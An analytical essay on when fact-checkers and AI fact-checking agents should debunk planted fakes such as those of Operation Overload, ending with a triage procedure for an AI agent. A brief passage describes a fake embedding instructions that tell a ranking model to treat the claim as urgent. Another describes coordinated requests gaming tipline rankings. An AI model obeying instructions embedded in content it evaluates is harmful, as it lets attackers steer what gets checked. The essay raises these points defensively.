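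As a simplified case, suppose 90% of false stories are convincing enough to fool an inattentive user, and users pay enough attention to catch 60% of those. Then 36% of false stories get past them. In the model, attention falls in proportion to the share of false stories that are convincing. If labels reduce that share to 80%, users catch only 53% of the convincing ones, and 37% of all false stories get past them. Labels reduce the share of false stories that get past users only if they cover more than a third of the convincing ones. This example holds the mix of true and false stories fixed, whereas in the full model the mix changes as people share. The result also depends on users being attentive to begin with, and real users who already pay little attention have less of it to lose.

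### Harm, deterrence and trust

The net-gain formula counts each believer equally, although believing in a fake cancer cure does more damage than believing that a refugee ate some tropical fish. For a single fake, this doesn't affect whether a check does more good than harm, as long as the people it persuades that the claim is false and the people it misleads would suffer equally from the belief. The difference in damage matters when a team has to choose which fake to check. If one check would leave 200 fewer people believing in the cancer cure and another would leave 2,000 fewer believing the fish story, checking the cure does more good if believing in it is more than ten times as harmful.

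The formula also treats each fake as a separate event, although checking one may change how many others appear. Cagé and colleagues found that Facebook users shared less misinformation after fact-checkers rated a story they had posted, which is a benefit the formula leaves out. The leaked reports from the Social Design Agency's circle suggest that debunks can lead professional propagandists to produce more. If a debunk leaves 300 fewer people deceived but helps a contractor get money for another fake that deceives 400, publishing it was a mistake. No one has measured how often that happens.

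A wrong verdict can do more damage than any of the fragments. If a checker wrongly confirms a fake to 50,000 people who had never heard of it and 20% of them believe the verdict, it creates 10,000 believers, the same number that 100 correct checks with the same audience would add. Once people learn of the mistake, they may also trust the checker's later verdicts less. If a correct check then lowers belief by nine percentage points instead of ten, every later check of a fake with 4 million viewers leaves 2,000 more people believing it.

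## How fact-checkers and their software choose what to check

The net-gain formula requires numbers that an editor rarely has when a false claim first appears, such as how many people will eventually see it. Fact-checkers use simpler rules instead, most of which depend on how far a claim has already spread.

### Rules for staying silent

Phillips (2018), in *The Oxygen of Amplification*, asked 50 people with close knowledge of the news media how journalists should cover trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists. For stories that are plainly false, Phillips passes on four questions from one of them:

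1. Has the story reached the tipping point, meaning that it has spread beyond the community where it began?
2. Would a debunk teach the public something, such as how manipulators use humour?
3. Is there something readers could do about it, politically or socially?
4. Is the risk of rewarding the falsehood in some stories worth taking to dislodge it in others?

Phillips advises journalists to leave the story alone for now if the answer to all four questions is no, so a single yes keeps it under consideration. The editor with the hospital clip would answer no to the first question, but could easily argue that the clip would teach people about stolen logos. Almost any fake could teach somebody something, so these questions would prevent few debunks.

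The Debunking Handbook is stricter. Lewandowsky and colleagues see little point in debunking a myth that isn't spreading widely or has no potential to do harm. Either reason is enough to stay silent, so a fact-checker following this advice wouldn't debunk the hospital clip at 200 views, however much harm it could do. For falsehoods that haven't appeared yet, they recommend publishing accurate information first if nobody has framed the subject, and otherwise warning people about the misleading techniques they are likely to see. A health ministry that expects rumours about closures could publish its hospital budget now, without mentioning any rumour.

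First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with online falsehoods, tried to define the tipping point at which a claim has spread enough to report on. According to its *5 Lessons for Reporting in an Age of Disinformation*, a claim reaches that point when it leaves a niche community, starts moving fast on one platform or crosses to other platforms. Journalists who report on a rumour too early publicise something that might have faded, but if they wait too long, it may have taken hold for good. No single number of views marks the tipping point, because it differs between countries and journalists learn to recognise it by monitoring.

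Operation Overload meets part of this definition without an audience. Its operators post the same story on Telegram, X and the Pravda network themselves, so it crosses platforms before anyone has read it. First Draft recognised this problem. Its *10 questions to ask before covering misinformation* treats reach as the number of humans who saw something, and acknowledges that this number can be hard and expensive to calculate.

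During a British election campaign, First Draft decided to write about one hoax after established media had carried it and the politician it concerned had responded. Its *Responsible reporting on disinformation* adds that for every hoax First Draft discussed publicly, it monitored several others that it never wrote about. Mainstream coverage is a reasonable sign that readers already know a story. But waiting for it works only if the first newsroom to publish had a good reason, and First Draft had seen newsrooms publish too early for fear that a competitor would get there first.

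Fact-checkers can also share their findings with a limited audience instead of publishing them or staying silent. After the French election of 2017, First Draft stopped relying on public debunks and mostly emailed its findings to subscribed newsrooms. It concentrated on stories that an algorithm from the company NewsWhip predicted people would share widely. It also asked whether fact-checkers should send corrections directly to accounts that had engaged with a fake story, which would avoid introducing the story to others.

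News outlets can go too far in ignoring false claims. Phillips (2024) writes in *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* that some outlets had learned the lessons about amplification "a little too well". They didn't report many of the most outrageous claims Donald Trump made on his own social network, so people who didn't seek them out were less aware of what he was telling his supporters. Voters have a reason to know what a presidential candidate says even when it is false, but they lose nothing by never hearing a correction of an anonymous clip that claims twelve hospitals are closing.

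### Scales of spread and harm

The rules above are for journalists deciding about a story. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, offers researchers a way to compare whole influence operations while they are still running. It needs only evidence that outsiders can observe:

| Category | What the researcher observes |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operation stays in one community on one platform |
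| 2 | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Elon Musk's repost of the USAID video clearly fits category 5. The scale is less reliable as a guide to whether to publish, because fact-checkers can change an operation's category by publishing. If a debunk counts as amplification, the first newsroom to publish one moves the operation into category 4, and a second newsroom may take that as proof that the operation has broken out.

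Category 6 is even easier to manipulate, because a call for violence is enough even if nobody sees it. At the end of August 2026, Overload circulated a video that falsely showed the actor Daniel Brühl threatening to shoot Chancellor Merz. Maristany de las Casas classes the post as incitement to violence and suspects that the increasingly extreme claims were a desperate attempt to get attention. If the scale is read literally, that one video puts a campaign with hardly any real audience in the highest category.

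The scale can also miss operations that don't need a large audience. For example, a page planted for chatbots can matter even if no person reads it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also considers people's individual conversations with AI systems, how embedded fake accounts are in a community, and the information inside the models.

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, rank individual claims instead of operations. Their FABLE framework is a questionnaire for fact-checkers and content moderators, and its name comes from its five dimensions. The table gives one question for each dimension and a plausible answer for the hospital clip on its first morning:

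| Dimension | Sample question | Hospital clip |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Does it question trust in public institutions? | Yes |
| Actionability | Does it include an explicit call to action? | No |
| Believability | Is there a lack of good public information refuting it? | Yes |
| Likelihood of spread | Do the people spreading it have a broad reach? | No |
| Exploitativeness | Does it introduce fear or unease? | Yes |

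These answers don't add up to a score. Sehat and colleagues think people have to decide whether, for example, physical harm matters more than damage to an election. They compare a post claiming that the COVID-19 vaccine makes women infertile with a candidate's accusation that a rival committed sexual assault. Both may spread widely and neither contains a call to action, but the first could do physical harm, while the second could damage a reputation and an election. An organisation can set a policy on which kind of harm matters more and use the questionnaire to compare claims of the same kind.

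The framework has had little testing. Four fact-checking experts reviewed it and found it useful, but Sehat and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a robust validation and that going through the questions takes time at first.

Whoever makes a fake also determines the answers to most of FABLE's questions. If the newsreader in the hospital clip urged viewers to block the entrance of their local hospital on Friday, the clip would rank higher on actionability. Only the likelihood of spread depends mainly on other people, and an attacker can pay to make a claim look likely to spread. FABLE helps an editor judge how much damage a belief would do, which is one of the things the net-gain formula leaves out, but the editor still needs a separate estimate of how many people have seen the claim.

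### How fact-checkers decide in practice

Sehat and colleagues also interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries. Few had a systematic method. Most relied on their own judgment and discussed claims with colleagues case by case, sometimes in a Messenger or Facebook group. All of them would prioritise a claim that could cause physical harm, such as one that provokes attacks on a minority or puts people off a vaccine. They also considered how far a claim had spread, and some said that publicising a claim with little reach was counterproductive.

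Fact-checkers also choose claims for reasons that have less to do with the public. They usually prefer claims they can clearly refute in reasonable time, and put off harder ones. Some of those working with social media platforms felt pressure to write as many fact-checks as possible because the platforms paid them per completed fact-check. Some also felt pressure to check whatever people were already discussing, since this brought traffic to their sites.

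These incentives favour checking a video with a broadcaster's stolen logo. One phone call to the broadcaster can settle it, the verdict is clear, and the article counts towards the total as much as one that took a week. A tired team with a quota has good reason to pick the planted fake over a misleading but partly true claim about cancer treatment, even if nobody on the team thinks the fake matters more.

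One interviewee wanted a tool that links versions of the same story on different platforms. Sehat and colleagues suggest that a message spreading as both text and video on several platforms is very likely to be popular. That inference is sensible for ordinary rumours but not for Overload, whose makers deliberately combine formats and post on several platforms, so the tool would make their own posting look like public interest.

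The sample may not represent the field well. Twelve of the 23 interviewees came through personal contacts. Eighteen worked for organisations with more than 12 employees, whereas most organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's later survey had ten or fewer full-time staff. Smaller teams probably have even less time for a formal procedure.

### Two answers to Operation Overload

In July 2025, after finding that the Overload campaign had almost no organic engagement, ISD recommended reporting on it in future only if it gained notable organic engagement, it changed its tactics, or large datasets revealed patterns that could help platforms and users detect its content. ISD argued that regular reports on a campaign with little impact could make it seem more influential, introduce its stories to new audiences and reduce trust in information generally. ISD wanted platforms to keep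 removing the posts and researchers to keep monitoring them.

The same year, CheckFirst urged journalists and fact-checkers to be wary of reporting on isolated fakes, and always to explain the wider campaign when they discuss a fake. A newsroom could follow both this advice and ISD's, because CheckFirst's is mainly about how to report and ISD's is about whether to report. But if a campaign carries on as before without finding an audience, ISD would have journalists say nothing, while CheckFirst's advice would allow an article about the campaign.

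Naming the campaign should make readers less suspicious of a denial by showing why it is needed. It also teaches them something they can use on the next fake, while debunking one clip helps only with that clip. But it doesn't remove the incentive shown in the Social Design Agency's leaked files, because a contractor who collects press cuttings would probably value an article about the whole campaign more than one about a single video.

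The next major test of whether ISD met its own conditions came with the German elections of 2026. On 4 September, two days before the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, it published Maristany de las Casas's study of 269 posts.

The campaign didn't meet the first condition, because the study, *An old dog with no new tricks*, found little sign of organic engagement. Whether it met the second is debatable. Its methods were old, as the study's title indicates, but its choice of targets was new. Bernhard (2026), in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen*, reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency had warned in mid-August that the campaign was focusing on state and local politicians for the first time.

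The third condition offers the best defence. The study describes patterns that can help people recognise the posts, such as a single sentence followed by the tags of many media organisations. Operators posted between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. German time, and 61.2% of the posts appeared between 3 p.m. and 7 p.m. Local monitoring groups with few staff could use these hours to decide when to watch. However, investigators had already described the mass tagging and the working week in 2024, and the dataset of 269 posts is not especially large. ISD followed its rule as written, but the third condition would permit almost any study that collects posts and finds a pattern.

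First Draft had warned that describing how investigators detect bots helps the operators avoid detection, but there is little sign that it did in this case. One of the best-known clues was that the operators didn't post on weekends. They could have defeated it by posting on a Saturday, but two years after investigators published it, they still weren't posting on weekends.

Some of the study's content is harder to defend, such as its pictures of fakes that make four different accusations against the same Left Party candidate, including sexual abuse of animals. Readers don't need to see any of these accusations to learn that the campaign tries one after another.

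In the study's conclusion, Maristany de las Casas warns that exposing the campaign could make its stories more visible and prove to whoever funds it that it is still relevant. He then describes two possible strategies. One is to expose the campaign when a post shows signs of gaining traction, and the other is to demonstrate the operators' weaknesses in advance as a "show of strength". The conditions of July 2025 do not include the second strategy, which would justify publishing even when nobody is watching the videos.

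By September, though, ISD could no longer choose whether Germans would hear of the campaign. Smirnova and Meyer note that Antibot4Navalny had given its data to the media, which then reported on the campaign extensively. ISD's *Russian information operations threatens upcoming German elections* (2026) records that Maristany de las Casas had himself spoken to DW for a fact-check, and he later spoke to *Der Spiegel*. In terms of the net-gain formula, the study probably introduced the campaign to relatively few people, because many of its readers would already have heard of it. Publishing before anyone else had covered the videos would have carried more risk.

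CORRECTIV and CeMAS published their own accounts on the same day as ISD. Bernhard's article for CORRECTIV, headlined "these Russian bots reach almost nobody", is the most interesting of the three because it debunks claims about the campaign's reach instead of its videos. Some journalists and politicians had believed, from the view counts on X, that the posts were reaching tens of thousands of people. Bernhard explains why they were wrong, and argues that the mix of languages, which even included Japanese, makes little sense if the aim was to persuade German voters directly.

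The German government had reached a similar view. In European Pravda's *Media* (2026), an Interior Ministry spokesperson says that the campaign was serious but had no significant reach online, and that the government was monitoring it without taking active countermeasures.

An article like Bernhard's can help readers who have never seen one of the videos but have heard that Russian bots are reaching a mass audience. It gives the operators coverage, but they would struggle to use it to convince their funders that the campaign is succeeding. ISD's rule would leave readers' exaggerated impression of the campaign's reach uncorrected whenever the campaign had no real audience and hadn't changed its methods.

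### Software that scores sentences

Researchers trained software to pick out sentences worth checking long before chatbots existed. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which introduces an annual competition for fact-checking software, defines check-worthiness as whether people should make the effort to find out if a claim is true. Assessing this is the first step in the lab's fact-checking sequence, before software looks for evidence or predicts a verdict.

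ClaimBuster, one of the earliest datasets for choosing which claims to check, contains 23,533 statements from American presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Human annotators sorted them into three groups, which *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes as non-factual, factual but not worth checking, and factual and worth checking. "I love this country" would belong in the first group, "I was born in Ohio" probably in the second, and "unemployment has doubled" in the third. A model trained on these examples scores new sentences, and a fact-checker can start with the highest-scoring ones.

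Researchers then test the model on sentences it has not seen. *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2026) used debates from 2012 to prepare its models and those from 2016 to test them. Annotators had marked 725 of the 2,740 test sentences as worth checking. The English test set from CheckThat! 2024 is much smaller, with 317 sentences, 107 of them marked as worth checking.

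Researchers often summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged sentences that are really worth checking, with recall *R*, the share of sentences worth checking that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A perfect model scores 1. A program that flags every sentence has perfect recall and scores about 0.42 on the ClaimBuster test and 0.50 on the CheckThat! test. A program that flags nothing has an accuracy of about 74% on the first test and 66% on the second, so a model can have fairly high accuracy without finding any claims worth checking.

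*When Hate Meets Facts* reports that, up to 2024, models specially trained to choose what to check consistently beat general language models that received only instructions. But it also cites a 2024 study by Majer and Šnajder in which language models with suitable instructions matched specially trained ones on most datasets. A newsroom could therefore describe its own criteria in plain English instead of labelling thousands of examples.

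The CheckThat! lab has since moved to other problems. Its check-worthiness datasets end in 2024, and its 2026 tasks include verifying numerical claims and writing complete fact-checking articles. Work on check-worthiness continues elsewhere, for example with *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training models that perform better on unfamiliar material.

High scores on these tests can be misleading because a much smaller share of sentences in real feeds is worth checking. Suppose a model finds 80% of the sentences worth checking and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On the ClaimBuster test, it would flag 580 sentences correctly and about 202 wrongly, for a precision of 74%. In a feed of 10,000 posts with 100 worth checking, it would flag 80 correctly and 990 wrongly. Its precision would fall to about 7%, and a person would have to read roughly 13 flagged posts to find one worth checking.

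An organised flood of requests wouldn't change a sentence's score, because with this kind of model the score depends on the sentence, not on how many people ask about it. That makes it harder to manipulate than a count of views or flags. But the hospital claim, with its precise number and named institution, could get a high score the first time. Thirty versions of the clip would each get a similar score, and if an editor looks at the top 50 items every morning, those versions could fill more than half the list. This would push other claims down, even though no single fake would rank higher. Grouping the versions first would prevent this.

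### Claim matching and tiplines

Claim matching starts by retrieving similar fact-checks. This step is fast because software compares lists of numbers that represent what each text means. But it also retrieves fact-checks of different claims on the same subject, so a language model has to judge whether each one applies.

*Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested how well models make that judgment in many languages. The results below come from three of the largest models in the study, given texts in their original language:

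| Model and instructions | Irrelevant fact-checks rejected | Relevant fact-checks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, simple question | 73% | 4% |
| Mistral Large, task description and examples | 91% | 19% |
| Command R+, simple question | 97% | 51% |
| Command R+, step-by-step reasoning | 63% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, task description | 64% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, task description and examples | 88% | 14% |

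The same model can be strict or lenient depending on its instructions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones should do better, but whoever sets up the system still has to choose between two kinds of error.

If a fact-checker has already debunked the hospital clip and thirty new versions arrive, Mistral Large would fail to match about one of them to the existing fact-check with the simple question, and nearly six with the description and examples. Each miss may lead someone to investigate the clip again unnecessarily. But the simple question also lets through more false matches. If the first step retrieves 20 irrelevant fact-checks, the model would wrongly accept about five of them with the simple question, compared with about two with the description and examples. Someone who asks about a real hospital closure might then be told, based on the old verdict, that the story is fake.

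The strict setting seems safer for private tiplines when no human reviews the answer, because a wrong match goes straight to a worried person. The lenient setting is better for sorting a newsroom's inbox, since an editor can quickly see that two stories differ.

The fact-checkers whom Sehat and colleagues interviewed found it hard to judge how far messages in encrypted apps had spread. The number of people who forward a message to a tipline may be the best evidence available, but it is also the easiest number for an organised campaign to increase.

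Claim matching can make this worse. Suppose a tipline receives 180 planted requests about the hospital clip and 20 sincere ones about 20 other claims. Without matching, the planted requests waste time, but each counts as one message. Matching software combines them into a single item with 180 requests and ranks it above the other 20 claims, which have one request each. The software matches the messages correctly, and the ranking is wrong only because it treats them as coming from 180 independent people.

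Counting each sender only once would barely reduce the number of requests. Debunk.org received 120 emails, 110 of them from Gmail, and found only three usernames that appeared twice, so removing repeat senders would have left about 117 requests. The links were more useful, since 362 led to Telegram, far more than to any other site. A system that compared links, arrival times and wording could have recognised most of the emails as one group, although some sincere people also use Gmail and find stories on Telegram.

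The wording of the emails will probably become a weaker clue. A Serbian fact-checker told SEE Check that the emails were always in English and full of words such as "scandal" and "shock", but a sender with a language model could write 180 different messages in fluent Serbian, some calm and some angry. The links are harder to vary, because the sender wants the recipient to find a particular fake.

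### Software that ranks claims by harm

A language model could also answer the FABLE questions and rank claims by the damage they might do. Sehat and colleagues suggested this in 2023 but did not test it. One of their reviewers thought that poor prioritisation might be the biggest problem with existing detection tools. The fact-checkers they interviewed wanted software to give reasons for rating a claim harmful, not just a score. One doubted that any tool could judge a story's importance better than somebody who knows the area. For example, most models and people would not recognise the name of a candidate for a state parliament, but a false accusation of murder against that candidate could decide a close race.

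Most of the questions concern the message itself, so requests alone wouldn't change a model's answers to them. The likelihood of spread is an exception if the model receives a count of requests or views. The main danger is that an attacker can write the message to suit the questions. If a campaign learns that calls for violence and threats to children move a claim up the list, it can add both to every video. A fake could even include instructions to the model, such as to treat the claim as urgent, and a poorly designed system might follow them.

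An editor could limit this by estimating harm and audience separately. The model would estimate how harmful it would be for people to believe the claim, and a person or another program would estimate how many real people had seen it. The editor would then have reason to keep monitoring a terrifying video with 40 real viewers, and might still check a mildly misleading post with 4 million. Multiplying the two estimates would be simpler, but an extreme enough fake could then score high enough to be checked despite having almost no audience.

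Tests of attacks on automated fact-checking mostly measure whether somebody can get a falsehood past the software. The CheckThat! lab included adversarial robustness among its topics in 2024. A typical test makes small changes to a text, such as swapping a word for a synonym, to see whether the software reaches a different conclusion even though a human would understand the text the same way. But an operator who sends verification requests wants the software to notice the fake, so a model could pass every such test and still put the planted clip at the top of the editor's list.

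## A triage procedure for an AI fact-checking agent

An AI fact-checking agent can run a whole investigation by itself, from reading a request to publishing a verdict. When someone sends it a suspicious video, it has to decide whether to investigate, what to tell the person who asked, and whether to say anything in public. It should make these decisions separately, because most of the risk of spreading a false claim comes from publishing. When a user tags Grok on X, for example, it can't answer without publishing the answer.

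Investigating a video exposes hardly anyone to it, because the agent only searches archives, compares footage and writes to a press office. If it contacts the health ministry about the hospital clip, it should ask for a private reply, because an unprompted public denial could make people suspicious, as some denials did in the experiments by Prike and colleagues.

A correct private answer rarely introduces the fake to anyone either. A public post can introduce it to thousands of people within an hour.

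Human teams often use the same threshold for investigating a claim and publishing a fact-check, because an investigation can take days and they want to publish something after that much work. An agent can investigate with little effort, so it can look into many claims that it never mentions in public.

### Working through one request

Suppose that three days after the hospital clip appeared, its counter shows 300,000 views. Someone writes to the agent from an unfamiliar address, links to the clip and asks whether it is real.

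The agent first compares the clip with fakes that fact-checkers have already investigated. It finds no verdict on this claim, but the link leads to a Telegram channel that has carried several earlier fakes. Tests of claim matching support this step, although models in those tests sometimes matched a claim to a fact-check of a different one. How much weight to give the channel's history is a matter of judgement, since an unreliable channel can also post a genuine video.

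Next, the agent asks other fact-checkers whether they have received the same request, and four of them have, all within an hour. Operation Overload, a real campaign, sent identical emails to several newsrooms, and Atanasova et al. advise journalists to keep a record of suspicious messages and share it with colleagues. The matching requests suggest that a campaign is behind them, but they don't show that the video is false, because a campaign could also ask about a genuine video that it hopes to discredit.

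The agent then estimates how many real people have seen the clip. Its record of the view counter shows that 280,000 views arrived within ten minutes on the second night, and excluding those leaves 20,000. The replies give a second estimate. Three of the 15 come from accounts that have spread planted fakes before, so the agent counts only 12. The misleading posts that Slaughter and colleagues studied had about one reply for every 1,300 views, so 12 replies would suggest about 16,000 views.

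Investigators have repeatedly found sudden bursts of views under planted fakes, so there is good evidence for excluding those bursts. Both estimates are rough, so the agent should record a range, such as 5,000 to 40,000 people.

To judge harm and urgency, the agent can use a model from Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, which grew out of a study of 250 false or misleading claims. It asks three questions in order:

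1. Would the claim give people who believe it a substantially false understanding?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm if they act on it?
3. Do those people have the means and the motivation to act, now or after hearing similar claims again?

The hospital clip clearly meets the first condition. The answer to the second question depends on the harm. It takes thousands of believers to change an election result or make a consumer boycott damaging. But one was enough for the attack on a Washington restaurant that followed "Pizzagate", a false story about a paedophile ring, and a single patient who believes the clip could miss an appointment. On the third question, patients can stay at home, but the clip gives no closing date, so they have little reason to do so tomorrow.

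Cunliffe-Jones recommends looking for evidence of belief in people's reactions. The agent finds no reply from anyone planning to cancel an appointment, and rates the clip as moderately harmful and not yet urgent. The questions make this rating more orderly, but it is still a judgement. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently, and wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what happens.

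The agent decides to investigate. The broadcaster replies that it never aired the report, and the agent finds the original footage in an old bulletin about something else. The ministry's published budget funds all twelve hospitals. Going to primary sources is established practice among fact-checkers, and here it is enough to settle the claim.

The agent now answers the sender, even though the request looks like part of a campaign. Experiments show that corrections reduce belief among people who have seen a claim, which is evidence that an answer would help a sincere sender. Whether to answer a suspected operator is a matter of judgement. An answer may attract more requests, as public responses to Overload seem to have done, but an agent can handle extra messages more easily than a newsroom can.

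### Choosing a public response

The agent then has four options:

| Public response | Who may first hear of the fake from it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | Nobody | The fake has few real viewers, could do little harm and seems unlikely to return |
| Entry in a register shared by fact-checkers | Other fact-checkers | The fake seems planted, or new versions are likely |
| Report on the campaign | Readers of the report | Several fakes reveal a method that people can learn to recognise |
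| Full public debunk | Anyone who sees the article, its headline or a screenshot | Many real people have seen the fake, or someone may soon act on it |

The agent can apply the net-gain formula to the hospital clip, using the same invented inputs as before, including a debunk that introduces the fake to 50,000 people. If the agent trusted the view counter, it would expect a debunk to leave about 1,400 fewer people deceived. With 16,000 real viewers, the debunk would leave about 20 more people deceived. The agent therefore records the clip in the register and keeps monitoring it. This choice is still a judgement, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

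The entry should include an archived copy of the clip, the earliest known post, the evidence, and the wording and arrival times of the requests, without the senders' names. A register would also reduce duplicated work, which Atanasova and colleagues considered a poor use of research time. Fact-checkers have already done something similar informally. SEE Check reports that members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network recognised Overload's emails as spam and passed examples to the investigators.

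Whoever runs the register has to control who can write to it. According to Cardiff University, War on Fakes, a Russian website launched the day before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, copies the look and language of Western fact-checkers. One false entry from such a site could reach every checker that trusts the register. An honest mistake could spread the same way, so an agent should look at the evidence in an entry before repeating its verdict.

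A report on the campaign is more suitable for a group of fakes than for a single clip. The agent could describe how the makers steal logos and buy views without repeating each accusation.

A public debunk can occasionally do harm even if everyone believes it. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption (2021)* models a rumour about a toilet paper shortage in Japan. In one simulation based on real data, sales were lowest when nobody shared the corrections, possibly because the corrections led people to expect others to panic and to buy some while they could. The simulation kept the spread of the rumour fixed, though the researchers expected false posts to spread further without corrections. An agent should still be cautious when the harm depends on what people think others will do, as with shortages and bank runs.

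If the agent recommends a debunk, a human editor should approve it before it is published. This is also a judgement. The editor may know, for example, that local people have been protesting about one of the twelve hospitals for months.

The agent should reopen the case if any of the following happens:

- The estimated real audience doubles.
- Someone with a large genuine following shares the clip, as Elon Musk did with the USAID video.
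- A news outlet repeats the claim.
- A hospital reports calls from worried patients.
- The ministry announces a real closure, or other new evidence casts doubt on the verdict.

The USAID video shows why a single powerful account matters, but the other triggers are judgement calls. If the verdict changes, the agent should write again to everyone who received the old one.

### Wording, links and pictures

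A suitable private answer might read: "The ministry's budget keeps all its hospitals open. The video you sent falsely says that some will close. The broadcaster never aired it, and the pictures come from an old report on another subject." The agent would add links to the budget and the broadcaster's statement.

This answer starts with the fact, but experiments give little reason to think the order affects belief. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,046 participants, on false claims about cancer. A "truth sandwich", which places the false claim between two statements of fact, worked no better than a correction that began with the false claim. Both formats were highly effective, including after two weeks. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reached a similar conclusion from four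 experiments.

The order may affect how people see the checker. In *Beyond Belief Correction (2024)*, readers of a truth sandwich thought better of fact-checkers' intentions and were less resistant to reading further fact-checks, but the researchers thought a more traditional format might be better for correcting beliefs. The best reason to put the fact first is that previews and screenshots often cut off the end of a message. This is a judgement that these experiments didn't test, because they showed people the whole correction.

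The correction's content seems to matter more. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) compared corrections that repeated the false details with a label, gave only the true details, or did both. Corrections that did both reduced belief the most, after a week and after a month. When people failed to recognise that a headline had been corrected, some of the shorter formats left them believing it more than they had at first. The combined format also gave people more time to study the correction, which may explain part of its advantage.

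Everyone in those experiments had seen the false headline before the correction, just as the person who writes to the agent has already seen the claim. The agent should therefore state the false claim once, call it false and give the correct information. There is less reason to repeat the details in a public post, because many readers may not have seen the claim before.

The answer also avoids distinctive phrases such as "twelve hospitals closure plan", because searching for them led people to unreliable sites in experiments by Aslett and colleagues. But a debunk that never uses the phrase may not appear when people search for it. The agent can leave the phrase out of private answers and social media posts, and include it on a web page meant to fill the data void. The evidence shows that such phrases are risky, but where to use them is a judgement.

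Archived links let readers inspect a fake without adding views to the original, and they keep working after a platform removes the post. They also protect readers if the original page's owner later adds malicious software. Atanasova and colleagues linked to archived copies of the fakes in their own investigation. The agent should put "FAKE" across the middle of any still image, where cropping can't easily remove it. Both precautions are judgements, because no experiment described here tested them.

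If the broadcaster has not yet replied, the agent should call the video "unverified", explain what it has checked and promise to write again. This is more useful than a vague warning. *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Twitter's "disputed" tags did little to change belief in Donald Trump's false claims about election fraud, and that some of his supporters became more likely to believe them. Earlier experiments on chatbots also found that an uncertain answer could raise or lower belief, depending on the model and the wording.

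Once the evidence clearly shows that a claim is false, the agent should rate it "false", the only rating that slowed the spread of stories in the Facebook study by Cagé and colleagues. If a video mixes a real budget cut with an invented hospital closure, the agent should rate the two claims separately instead of calling the whole video "partially true".

### Private and public corrections

People who post a falsehood are more likely to delete it if others can see the correction. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 posts on X that had received at least one proposed Community Note. X makes a note public once its helpfulness score reaches 0.4. The researchers compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below that threshold, and found that posters were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note. The study itself,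 *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, also reports that public notes led posters to delete sooner.

The notes below the threshold were "private" in that only Community Notes contributors could see them. Nobody sent them to the post's author as a personal message, so the study doesn't compare a public correction with the kind of private answer the agent would send.

The researchers think that users delete posts to protect their reputations, and verified users were particularly quick to do so. An operator with a disposable account has no reputation to protect. A public note might persuade a local politician who sincerely shared the hospital clip to delete it, but probably not the person who planted it. The note may also do harm, since the Twitter users whom Mosleh and colleagues publicly corrected went on to share lower-quality news. The agent could first contact the politician privately,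 but this too is a judgement.

If the agent does respond on X, it shouldn't repost the clip with a warning. Vraga and Bode, in *Correcting What's True*, showed students a simulated Facebook feed containing either a false story about fluoride lowering intelligence or a true one about a tick bite causing an allergy to red meat. Whether the poster called the story true or false made no difference to what the students believed. When the poster had called it false, only about 30% of students remembered this, and roughly a third thought the poster had called it true.

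Replies worked better. Students believed the story less when two people replied that it was false and linked to fact-checks. But the replies had the same effect on the true story. The linked fact-checks had inconclusive headlines, so the people replying could claim the fact-checks supported either verdict. Vraga and Bode advise fact-checkers to put the verdict in the headline, and the agent should do the same so that an attacker can't use its articles to discredit a genuine video.

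A single short reply may achieve much less. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* describes an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In India and Brazil, short corrections from other users slightly reduced belief in misinformation, often by too little to be statistically significant. The effects in the United Kingdom were even smaller. This strengthens the case for the agent staying silent under an obscure post, because a public reply would probably help few people.

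### Objections to the procedure

A procedure that looks for coordinated requests will sometimes treat honest people as suspects. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 sincere requests and 50 planted ones, and flags 90% of the planted requests and 2% of the sincere ones. It then flags 65 requests, of which 20, nearly a third, are sincere. An unfamiliar sender isn't suspicious, because most users of an AI checker ask only occasionally. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the people in their sample had called on Grok just once.

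The agent should therefore answer flagged and unflagged senders the same way. The flag should affect only how much a request counts as evidence of public interest. Hundreds of sincere people might still be flagged by mistake if they copy the same message from a family chat group, so a person should occasionally read a sample of the flagged requests.

Another objection to staying silent is that someone who can't find a debunk of the hospital clip may conclude that fact-checkers checked it and found it true. The implied truth effect gives this objection some experimental support. The agent can state on its public page that the absence of a verdict means nothing, and answer anyone who asks. That doesn't help people who never ask, which is one reason to publish sooner when a fake could cause serious harm.

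Unpublished verdicts also make political bias harder to detect. If the agent debunked fakes about one party and left fakes about its rival in the register, outsiders would see only the debunks. The agent should record its reasons for every decision, including decisions not to publish, and let outside auditors read them. It could also test itself by swapping the parties' names and checking whether its decision changes. Auditors shouldn't expect equal numbers of debunks for each party, because a propaganda campaign may attack one party far more than another.

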